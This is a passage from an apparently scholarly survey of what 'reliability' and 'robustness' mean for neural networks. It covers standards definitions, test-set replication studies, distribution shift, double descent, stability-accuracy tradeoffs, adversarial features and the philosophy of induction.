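By these definitions, reliability concerns the conditions people expect and robustness concerns a wider range, so a distribution shift can fall under both. A clinic should expect its X-ray units to need software updates, so Mia's failure after such an update showed that it was neither reliable in NIST's sense nor robust.

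NIST's definition of reliability also includes a period of time, unlike the measures above. Suppose a network reads 200 images a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error on each one, independently of the others. It has an 82% chance of getting through a day without such an error, but only a 2% chance of getting through 20 days. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they do not calculate this kind of figure for agents because it requires an agreed meaning of "failure", a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, all of which agents lack. For example, people may disagree about whether an agent has failed if it gets the right result by an unsafe route.

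ISO's documents differ from NIST's in the range of conditions that robustness covers. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021), an overview of robustness tests for neural networks, requires a system to keep up its performance "under any circumstances", which no network can do. Its procedure is more practical: developers first state what should be robust and how they will measure it, which resembles Freiesleben and Grote's demand for a target and a tolerance. The report sorts methods into statistical tests on datasets, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials, and notes that each covers only part of robustness.

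ISO's quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, makes robustness a part of reliability. A related specification (ISO, 2024) lists robustness as an attribute of reliability, alongside maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Under this scheme, a lack of robustness makes a network less reliable. Tamir and Shech, by contrast, hold that a network can be fully reliable without being robust. The ISO and NIST wording may still change, because ISO is drafting a second edition of its quality model and NIST is revising its framework.

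NIST is also writing guidance on testing language models with benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the researchers who ran the agent study, urges NIST to include repeated runs and changed conditions. It argues that accuracy alone does not measure the reliability that NIST's own framework requires.

### Which measure fits which term

A report that calls a network "robust" or "reliable" is easier to interpret if it names the measure used. For each measure, the following table lists the author whose definition it fits best and the term that author uses.

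| Measure | What varies | What must hold | Whose term it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error and generalisation gap | The cases, within one source | Few errors and a small gap | Reliability for Tamir and Shech; for King, low training error is part of reliability and a small gap is part of robustness |
| Worst-case accuracy | Each input, in any way up to a set distance | The answer stays correct | Robustness for Cohen and colleagues; closest to reliability for King |
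| Certified radius | Each input, in any way up to the radius | The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, right or wrong | Robustness for Cohen and colleagues and for Freiesleben and Grote; reliability for King |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | Image quality, by stated kinds and amounts of damage | Accuracy falls little | Robustness for Freiesleben and Grote and for NIST |
| Accuracy on field data | Place, time, equipment and people together | Accuracy stays high or falls little | Robustness for King, for Tamir and Shech, and for NIST |
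| Posterior agreement | Each case, between two versions | The predictions stay the same, right or wrong | Robustness for Carvalho and colleagues and for Freiesleben and Grote |
| Success on all of $k$ runs | Only chance | Every run succeeds | Closest to reliability for NIST |
| Outcome consistency | Only chance | All runs succeed or all fail | Consistency, a part of reliability, for Rabanser and colleagues |
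| Accuracy kept after rewording | The wording of the task | Accuracy falls little | Robustness, a part of reliability, for Rabanser and colleagues |

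## Whether meeting one criterion brings the others

Invented models can meet one of these criteria and fail the rest. The model that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable but wrong about half the time, and the side-cue model has no generalisation gap but fails in use. But nobody builds such models on purpose, and meeting one criterion might still bring the others in networks that people actually train. If it did, a developer could measure accuracy on new data from the same source, which is easy, and assume that the network meets the other criteria.

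### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019 researchers had compared image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost ten years. Whenever they kept a change because it raised the score, they may have fitted their networks a little more closely to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took new images from the original sources and had people check the labels under the original instructions.

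Every network did worse on the new images:

| Network | Accuracy on the original test images | Accuracy on the new ones | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| An early network on CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Best network on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, an early network, on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues did not attribute the drops to overfitting to the old test images either. Overfitting should have made the later networks, which came out of more rounds of tuning, gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the original test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones, and the ranking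 of the networks hardly changed. Reuse of the test set could still have caused a kind of overfitting that inflated every network's score by the same amount.

Other competitions show the same pattern. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a follow-up study of Kaggle, a website where thousands of teams may compete on one dataset. Teams' rankings on the public leaderboard strongly predicted their rankings on data the organisers had kept private.

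Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. ImageNet's makers had shown each candidate image to several paid workers and kept it if most agreed that it showed the named object. Recht and colleagues made three versions of their new test set, all with correct labels, which differed only in how often workers had picked the images. In the version where workers had picked images 73% of the time on average, networks' accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. This detail of data collection therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the accuracy range of the networks developed since AlexNet.

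*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the version with the 11.8-point drop, which was meant to match the original test set on this measure, did not. With only about ten workers per image, some poor images score well by luck. For example, an image that half of all workers would pick has a 17% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. The pool of new candidates contained many more poor images than the original test set, so more got in by luck. When 40 new workers rated each image, they picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, give or take 1.5.

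The networks were not badly overfit to the old test images, but they lost accuracy on new ones that a person would call the same kind of picture. People labelling CIFAR-10 images were about equally accurate on both sets. Avoiding overfitting preserved the networks' ranking but not their accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the step from an ImageNet score to performance on other image-classification problems as a separate inference that needs its own evidence.

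### Familiar and shifted accuracy

The regular pattern in these results turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on familiar data, from the same source as its training data, and on shifted data. Let $a$ be the familiar accuracy, $a'$ the shifted accuracy, and $F$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For many shifts, nearly all the models fitted

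$$F(a') = u\,F(a) + v,$$

with the same $u$ and $v$ for old methods and new ones, small training sets and large ones, short training and long.

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple way such a line could arise. In their model, each image has a difficulty and each network a skill, and a network is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. Making all the images harder by the same amount then lowers $F(a)$ by the same amount for every network. With $u = 1$ and $v = -0.5$, a network with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on shifted data, and one with 98% gets 94%. The better network loses four points and the worse one twelve, even though the images became harder by the same amount for both. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned better features, because it may simply result from higher accuracy on familiar data.

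How close the models come to the line depends on the shift. $R^2$, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

| Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to those of later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to those from new cameras, for networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
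| The same, for networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

For a sixth shift, in the Camelyon17 dataset, there was no clear line. The dataset contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains tumour. Among networks with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

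*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a way to check, without any correct answers, whether the line holds for a given shift. The method compares how often pairs of networks agree on familiar data and on shifted data. When the networks' accuracies closely followed a line, their rates of agreement followed the same line. For shifts such as Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement closely followed a line. A clinic with several networks could therefore use its own unlabelled images to judge whether accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to accuracy on those images.

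The line also suggests that the best way to do well on shifted data is to do well on familiar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had found some support for this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared ordinary training with methods designed for data from unfamiliar sources across seven datasets, and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as any of those methods.

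But familiar and shifted accuracy can also move in opposite directions. The side-cue and core-cue models do so by construction. Teney, Oh and colleagues found milder versions in real data (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, retrained only the last layer of each, and recorded the accuracy after each of ten passes through the data. Over training, familiar accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The pattern was much clearer when they also trained sets of last layers that had to rely on different features. Four of five other datasets showed the pattern to some extent.

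Teney and colleagues think that earlier studies missed the pattern because of how they chose their models. When the team plotted only the fully trained networks from their own experiment, with all ten starting points together, the pattern disappeared. If they are right, researchers who pick networks by their accuracy on familiar data will sometimes discard the ones that do best on other data, and will then find no sign that they did.

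Most of this work concerned image classifiers that are small by today's standards. More recently, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether language models that do well on one kind of shifted data also do well on others. They took two families of openly available models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters, and trained them further on 128 examples of a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on seven other datasets for the same task. These are the results for the largest model in each family after training on one of the datasets, where guessing would score 50%:

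| Model | Familiar data | SciTail (shifted) | PAWS (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 96.1% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 | 98.0% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

Neither model is simply the more robust one. OPT does better on SciTail and is guessing on PAWS, and OLMo2 does better on PAWS.

Models that do well on familiar data tend to do well on shifted data too. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated, at many points during training, how much better or worse a model did on each shifted dataset than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. They checked whether these differences rose and fell together across datasets. For some pairs of datasets they did, and for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could move together in one model and in opposite directions in another, and larger models showed no stronger pattern. The study covers a single task, and the models' original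 training may have included some of the test data. Still, it is a good reason to follow Freiesleben and Grote in saying which changes a network is robust to.

### When a perfect fit does no harm

Textbooks traditionally draw test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as added parameters reduce underfitting, then rises as the model starts to fit the noise in its training data. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues showed that test error often peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues soon found it in modern networks for classifying images and translating text, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong.

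A small case shows why. Suppose someone fits a linear model to 100 training cases, each with $p$ independent, normally distributed features, and that the answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If several settings of the weights fit equally well, the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. The extra squared error on new cases that comes from fitting the noise is, on average,

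$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{99-p}\ \text{ for } p \le 98, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{100}{p-101}\ \text{ for } p \ge 102.$$

| Features | Fits the training data perfectly? | Extra error from noise, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0.11 |
| 50 | No | 1.0 |
| 90 | No | 10 |
| 98 | No | 98 |
| 102 | Yes | 100 |
| 200 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.11 |

With about 100 features, hardly any choice of weights fits all the cases, and the weights that do are very large because the model has to match every noisy answer. With 1,000 features, infinitely many choices fit, and the smallest weights among them spread the noise so thinly that it barely affects the prediction for a new case. The noise then does as little harm as it would with ten features, even though the model has fitted all of it.

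Small weights also spread the real pattern thinly. If all 1,000 features matter equally, the model misses about 90% of the pattern, in squared terms. In 2020 Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a linear model can avoid both problems. Roughly, the pattern must lie in a few strong directions in the data, and there must be a very large number of weak directions to absorb the noise. They called the result benign overfitting.

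These findings make it harder to equate "robust" with "not overfit", as King does. Suppose that 5% of all labels are wrong at random, so that no network can have a test error below 5%. One network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and has a test error of 5.5%. Another does not fit the wrong labels, and has a training error of 5% and a test error of 5.5%. They do equally well on new cases, but the generalisation gap is 5.5 points for the first and 0.5 points for the second. The invented lookup table that falls back on the core cue also had a harmless gap, and double descent makes it likely that many real networks do too. King could reply that "overfit" should mean only that a network does badly on new data. But then "not overfit" just means that the network generalises, and a developer can no longer detect overfitting by comparing training and test error.

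Fitting the training data perfectly can worsen a network's performance on shifted data without worsening it on familiar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments with coloured digits and satellite images in which the researchers made some training labels wrong. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. When many were wrong, this relation reversed. For the satellite images, the usual relation returned when training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using incidental details of the image, which a shift is likely to change.

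Memorising wrong labels also damages local stability. If 2,500 of 50,000 training images have wrong labels, a network that fits them all gives wrong answers for those 2,500 images. The region of wrong answers around each one may be so small that few test images fall in it, so test error hardly changes. But an attacker can alter nearby images so that they do fall in it. Sanyal and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is one source of adversarial examples. Fitting wrong labels can therefore lower worst-case accuracy even when it barely affects test error.

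### Whether stability costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) argues that for some tasks no network can be both highly accurate and stable. Its example has one strong cue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong cue is either +1 or −1 and matches the right answer in 95% of cases, and each of 10,000 weak cues varies with a standard deviation of 1 and leans towards the right answer by only 0.03 on average. One weak cue is almost useless by itself, but the average of all of them gives the right answer in 99.9% of cases.

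An attacker who can change every reading by 0.06 barely affects the strong cue but makes all the weak ones tend to indicate the wrong class. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on the weak cues then falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary cases is vulnerable to this attack. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong cue is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. The classifier can be wrong in at most 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak cues in at least four fifths of these contradictions. The attack makes 95% of cases look just like them, except that the strong cue is now right. The classifier still follows the weak cues at least four fifths of the time, so it gets at most a fifth of these cases right, which is 19% of the total. In the remaining 5%, every kind of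 cue points to the wrong answer.

The weak cues help on ordinary data, so the classifier is not making a mistake by using them. But the argument depends on the data distribution. For a large family of other distributions, *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* proves that a network can be both accurate and stable. We need experiments to tell which kind of distribution real images more closely resemble. In experiments with images, training against attacks has usually reduced accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

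Overlap between classes also limits how robust any classifier can be. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) counts a classifier as robust at an input only if its answer is correct, not just constant, throughout the input's neighbourhood. With two classes, the lowest possible rate of failure by this standard is at least twice the lowest possible ordinary error rate. If the best possible classifier is wrong in 5% of cases, every classifier fails to be robust in at least 10%. This limit does not determine whether making a particular network more stable would lower its accuracy.

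Other theorems point the opposite way, from stability to good performance on new data. An early one, by Xu and Mannor, divides all possible cases into $K$ regions. Suppose that a training procedure always produces a model whose loss on a training case differs by at most $\epsilon$ from its loss on any other case in the same region. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training cases,

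$$R(f) \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f) + \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R(f)$ is the expected error, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}(f)$ is the training error, and both lie between 0 and 1. In words, a model that fits its training data and treats similar cases similarly will do well on new cases from the same source. This is close to a proof that reliability in King's sense prevents overfitting.

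The bound is hard to use because shrinking the regions lowers $\epsilon$ but raises $K$. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, 10,000 regions and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about 0.10. With a million regions it is 1.04, and the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. A million regions is not many for images, since splitting the range of each of just 20 pixel values in half gives more.

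Than, Phan and Vu (2025), in *Gentle Local Robustness Implies Generalization*, found a deeper problem. If some healthy patients and some patients with pneumonia have X-rays that look alike, even the best possible classifier must get some of these cases wrong. Some region then contains both a case it gets right, with a loss of 0, and a case it gets wrong, with a loss of 1, so $\epsilon$ is 1. The bound on the error is therefore at least 1, however much data there is. Such a bound is called vacuous, because the error can never exceed 1 anyway. Drawing the regions differently does not help, and a later improvement by Kawaguchi and colleagues does not change $\epsilon$. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a good but imperfect classifier generalises.

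To keep the worst region from determining the bound, Than and colleagues replace $\epsilon$ with an average over regions, weighted by the number of training cases in each. Within each region, they use the typical difference in loss instead of the largest. They tested the new bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 regions. The older bound was between 1.33 and 1.53 for every network, as was a version that averaged over regions but kept the largest difference within each. With typical differences, the bound fell to between 0.55 and 0.92. It is no longer vacuous, but it is still loose, since the networks' real error rates were between 16% and 30%.

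The new bound is of little use as a substitute for testing, because Than and colleagues had to estimate the differences in loss from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and anyone who has those images can count a network's mistakes on them. The bound is more useful as an explanation, though it explains something narrower than the paper's title suggests. A region holds 128 training images on average, and stability here means that a network is about equally accurate across them. A network can be stable in this sense and still be vulnerable to an attacker, because the small altered regions that an attacker looks for almost never appear in ordinary data.

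The two kinds of theorem are therefore compatible. A model that is stable and fits its training data well also does well on new data from the same source, but for some tasks no model is both stable enough and a good enough fit. For example, the classifier that uses only the strong cue is stable and has almost no generalisation gap, but it is less accurate than an unstable one.

Neither theorem covers data from other sources. Recht and colleagues included one network trained against attacks in their study, and its accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images was almost exactly what its accuracy on the old ones predicted, so stability against tiny changes gave it no advantage on the new images.

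### Five properties measured together

Most of these studies compare two criteria at a time. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured five in the same networks. They used 521 image classifiers for three tasks: naming animals in wildlife photographs, naming the use of land in satellite images, and finding tumours in the Camelyon17 slides. Each network got a score for

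- accuracy on familiar data;
- the share of that accuracy it kept under three distribution shifts;
- the share it kept under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 3 of 255 brightness steps;
- calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matched how often it was right;
- detection of inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Corso and colleagues use "reliability" for all five properties together, so robustness is again a part of it. To compare the properties, they sorted the networks into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average, and calculated $R^2$ for every pair of scores. Most values were below 0.2. Networks that kept more accuracy under shifts were also better calibrated in all three tasks. Networks with higher accuracy on familiar data were slightly worse at resisting attacks. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' argument, but the effect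 is much weaker than in their example. Other links appeared in only one task.

Corso and colleagues conclude that the properties are largely independent. They attribute this to underspecification, meaning that networks trained for one property can still vary in the others. But the properties are not completely independent. An $R^2$ of 0.2 is a correlation of about 0.45, so a network well above average on one property would still tend to be somewhat above average on the other.

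Subtracting the group averages also removed the effect of training methods, some of which improved several properties at once. Combining the outputs of up to five networks raised every score except the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and starting from a large network already trained on other images also raised most scores. A developer who knows only how a network was trained and that it has one good score can infer little about its other scores, but choosing a better method can still improve most of them. The exception was training against attacks, which was the only method that consistently helped against attacks but lowered both accuracy on familiar inputs and robustness to shifts on the wildlife photographs.

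The 2023 study covers only image classifiers. Rabanser and colleagues' later results for language-model agents look similar, because the more robust agents were not always more consistent.

To show that the criteria are really one, researchers would need a single score that predicts all the others, for networks and shifts that were not used to find the relation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes something similar for accuracy, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores already known. When two models differ by at least five points on a benchmark, the method ranks them correctly 92.1% of the time. But that result could come from general ability, which would raise scores across benchmarks, and it doesn't show that the same models are stable or well calibrated. The relation between criteria would also have to hold after researchers controlled for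 accuracy on familiar data, as Boglioni and colleagues did, and searched for networks that break it, as Teney and colleagues did.

The link between two properties would also have to hold when someone changes one of them on purpose. Calibration and accuracy fail this test. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all of a network's class scores by the same positive number before turning them into probabilities. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's confidence changes but its answers do not. Calibration and accuracy are therefore different properties, even if they are closely correlated in some collection of networks.

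## Which inputs count as similar and which changes matter

Nearly every sense of "reliable" and "robust" depends on a judgement that two inputs are similar, that two tasks are the same or that a change should make no difference. King, for example, calls a model unreliable if "relevantly similar" inputs produce drastically different outputs, but does not say which similarities are relevant. Engineers often measure similarity by the distance between pixel values, which is easy to compute but a poor guide to what a picture means.

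Brightening an entire chest X-ray of healthy lungs, 224 by 224 pixels, does not change the diagnosis, but adding a faint spot of 10 by 10 pixels might, because the spot could be an early tumour.

| Change to the X-ray | Largest change to any pixel | $\ell_2$ distance | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.2 brighter | 0.2 | 44.8 | Same |
| A spot 0.1 brighter than before | 0.1 | 1.0 | May differ |

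By both measures, the brighter picture is further from the original than the picture with the spot, although only the spot changes the meaning. Any radius that includes the brighter picture therefore also includes the one with the spot. A classifier with a certified radius of 2 around the healthy X-ray would have to give the same answer for the picture with the spot, and so would miss the tumour.

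*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) distinguishes two faults: too much sensitivity to meaningless changes and too little sensitivity to meaningful ones. GoogLeNet's mistake about the panda was an example of the first. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced the second in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes that human labellers judged to alter an image's class, but networks with strong defences, some of them certified, still gave their original answers. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that networks trained to be stable within a set distance were more prone to this fault than undefended ones. Worst-case accuracy does not detect the fault because it counts the original label as correct everywhere within that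 distance.

A better measure for this X-ray would subtract the average brightness before comparing pictures. The brighter picture would then be at distance 0, and the one with the spot would still be at about 1. But a program that flags over-exposed X-rays has to react to the change in brightness, which this measure ignores.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more general form of this problem, which he called the new riddle of induction. He defined something as "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since $t$ has not arrived, also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds after $t$. Everyone expects them to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

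One answer is that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" means blue before $t$ or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards, and would find "green" suspicious for the same reason. Goodman called a word "projectible" if we can properly extend it from past cases to new ones. He concluded that we favour "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

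W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice certain similarities because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust our sense of what is alike. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that this does not show that other similarities are useless for prediction. A neural network has no such evolutionary history, and it may find patterns that no person would have noticed and extend them to new cases.

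### Learning from labels that look wrong

Buckner was responding to an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ilyas and colleagues suspected that attacks change features that predict the answer but that people cannot see. Many researchers had instead treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

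They began with a network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, say of a dog, they chose a target class, such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as "cat". They then labelled the altered picture "cat", though to a person it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

They made one training set with random target classes and another in which each class always got the same wrong label, so that every dog became a cat. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet:

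| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. *Robust Feature Leakage*, a published exchange about the experiment, discusses a possible alternative explanation for the 63.3%, which is that a small alteration can also carry a little of the target class's visible pattern. That cannot explain the 43.7%, because with fixed wrong labels, a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to label dogs as cats and would get ordinary dogs wrong.

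Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let $y$ be +1 or −1, depending on the right answer. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

for some $\rho > 0$, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$, where $\Delta$ is the set of alterations an attacker may make. The average of the 10,000 weak cues in Tsipras and colleagues' example is useful but not robust. Its usefulness is about 0.95, but an attacker who can move every cue by 0.06 changes this to −0.95.

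The verdict depends on $\Delta$, which people choose. A change of 0.06 is tiny compared with the variation in any single cue, but it is six standard deviations of the average. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in a simple mathematical model, vulnerability comes from this kind of mismatch between the distance used to limit the attacker and the distance implied by how the data vary. They conclude that networks use features that are fragile only "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

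### Signal, noise and artefact

Buckner accepts that such features are not mere noise, since noise peculiar to one training set would not help with new pictures. But he warns that they could be artefacts, patterns that the method of observation creates, rather than real properties of dogs or pandas. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps to predict where the light source is, although the scene contained no such streak. Buckner also recalls a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine, so the jagged pattern in his vision predicted that he was there even though it was not part of the forest.

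A feature that people cannot perceive is not necessarily an artefact. Many animals, including birds, have a kind of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to a person can be striking to another bird. Buckner therefore wants a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces. He suggests classifying the features, tracing each kind to the design choices behind it, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether intervening on the feature changes anything else.

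Buckner starts the classification from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). One of Goh's examples combines many features that are each of little use, and Buckner thinks a mature science might keep features like this. The other mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Buckner sees little reason to keep such mixtures, because the robust part would predict better alone. Ilyas and colleagues argue that mixtures cannot explain their results, because networks trained on mixtures would not have done well on ordinary pictures.

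In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect carried out Buckner's check with different methods. They made CIFAR-10 pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One way used labels. The other three did not, and one of these had a network fill in missing parts of a picture. With robust features, every method kept at least 79% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary pictures, but with non-robust features the worst method kept only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

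This suggests, but does not prove, that the features are artefacts. Li and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured that method of training. A feature can also be real even if some observers cannot detect it, as the plumage example shows.

There is also more than one kind of adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared each attacked network with four others trained in the same way from different random starting points. Some alterations, which they call "adversarial bugs", fooled only the attacked network. When they deliberately created bugs and then made small changes to the pictures by flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring them, the attacked network returned to its original answer about 86% of the time. After an ordinary attack, it kept the wrong answer through the same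 changes about 95% of the time. Very weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features that all the networks used.

A rival explanation makes it harder to separate real features from artefacts. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by letting them overlap. The overlaps usually do little harm because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 activates the target by 0.5. The features may be real while the interference between them is an artefact of how the network stores them. This would also explain why networks can learn from the altered pictures.

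Gorton and Lewis showed that, in small models, changing the amount of superposition changed vulnerability to attacks, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it directly, so they do not claim that it is the only cause of vulnerability.

### Features for which nobody has a concept

If some of these features are real, a network might succeed for reasons that nobody understands. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem. The features predict well across large bodies of data, but people have no concept for them. In the Clever Hans problem, by contrast, the features fail on new data.

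Boge uses SciNet to illustrate how this could happen. SciNet is a network that predicts the later positions of a simulated pendulum from its earlier ones, which it compresses into three internal numbers. After training, one number varied with the pendulum's damping constant, another varied with its spring constant, and the third barely changed. Nobody had given SciNet these concepts, but the researchers could recognise the two constants only because they already knew what to plot the numbers against. If a number had tracked a quantity that no physicist had thought of, they would not have known what to look for.

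Removing a feature to see whether the network needs it also requires researchers to have a concept of that feature already. In a study of simulated particle collisions that Boge describes, Chang and colleagues could reweight the data to remove the information about a new particle's mass because physicists already had the concept of mass. In one of their two test cases, this alone reduced the network's performance to chance.

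Good predictions from an unfamiliar feature could therefore come from a discovery or from a shortcut, and a test on data from the same source cannot distinguish them. Success on data from very different sources would be evidence for a discovery. Boge worries that people could then predict more than they understand. Buckner is more hopeful, because a feature that people cannot grasp might still let them control things. For example, if changing the feature made a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the feature was not a mere artefact.

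### Networks that must react to small changes

A network used to search for new particles can fail by ignoring a small difference between inputs. Physicists have an autoencoder reconstruct collisions, then examine those whose reconstruction error is above a threshold. Suppose the error for an ordinary collision is 0.6 lower than the threshold, and a collision involving an unknown particle is at a distance of 0.3 from the ordinary one. If the error obeys a Lipschitz bound with $L = 1$, it can be at most 0.3 higher for the second collision, so the autoencoder is guaranteed to miss the new particle. Detecting it would require an $L$ of at least 2.

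Koberinski's *Searching high and low* describes a real search of this kind by the ATLAS collaboration at CERN. The physicists trained an autoencoder on 1% of the data from the collider's second run. They represented each collision as a table with 1,287 independent entries, which the network compressed to 200 numbers. The network detected artificial anomalies but found no statistically significant sign of new physics in the remaining data. Koberinski notes that this method makes use of a network's bias towards its training data, which is usually a fault.

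The bias has to favour the right features, though, which raises Goodman's riddle again. Finke and colleagues' autoencoder flagged complicated images and missed simple ones, and Koberinski warns that a network may pick up "non-projectable features". Training on collisions from several years, recorded under different selection procedures, makes the network less likely to learn patterns that come from how one year's data were recorded rather than from the physics.

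Physicists also have to choose how to measure a rebuilding error. King lists several options, including the average absolute error and the average squared error. Suppose the network gets one entry wrong by 0.5 in one table and 100 entries wrong by 0.01 each in another. The absolute errors add up to 0.5 and 1.0, so the second table looks more unusual. The squared errors add up to 0.25 and 0.01, so the first table looks more unusual. Which measure is better depends on whether new physics would show up as one large deviation or many small ones, and nobody knows that in advance. Koberinski concludes that there is no context-independent way to set the conditions for success in such a search.

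### People, causes or purposes

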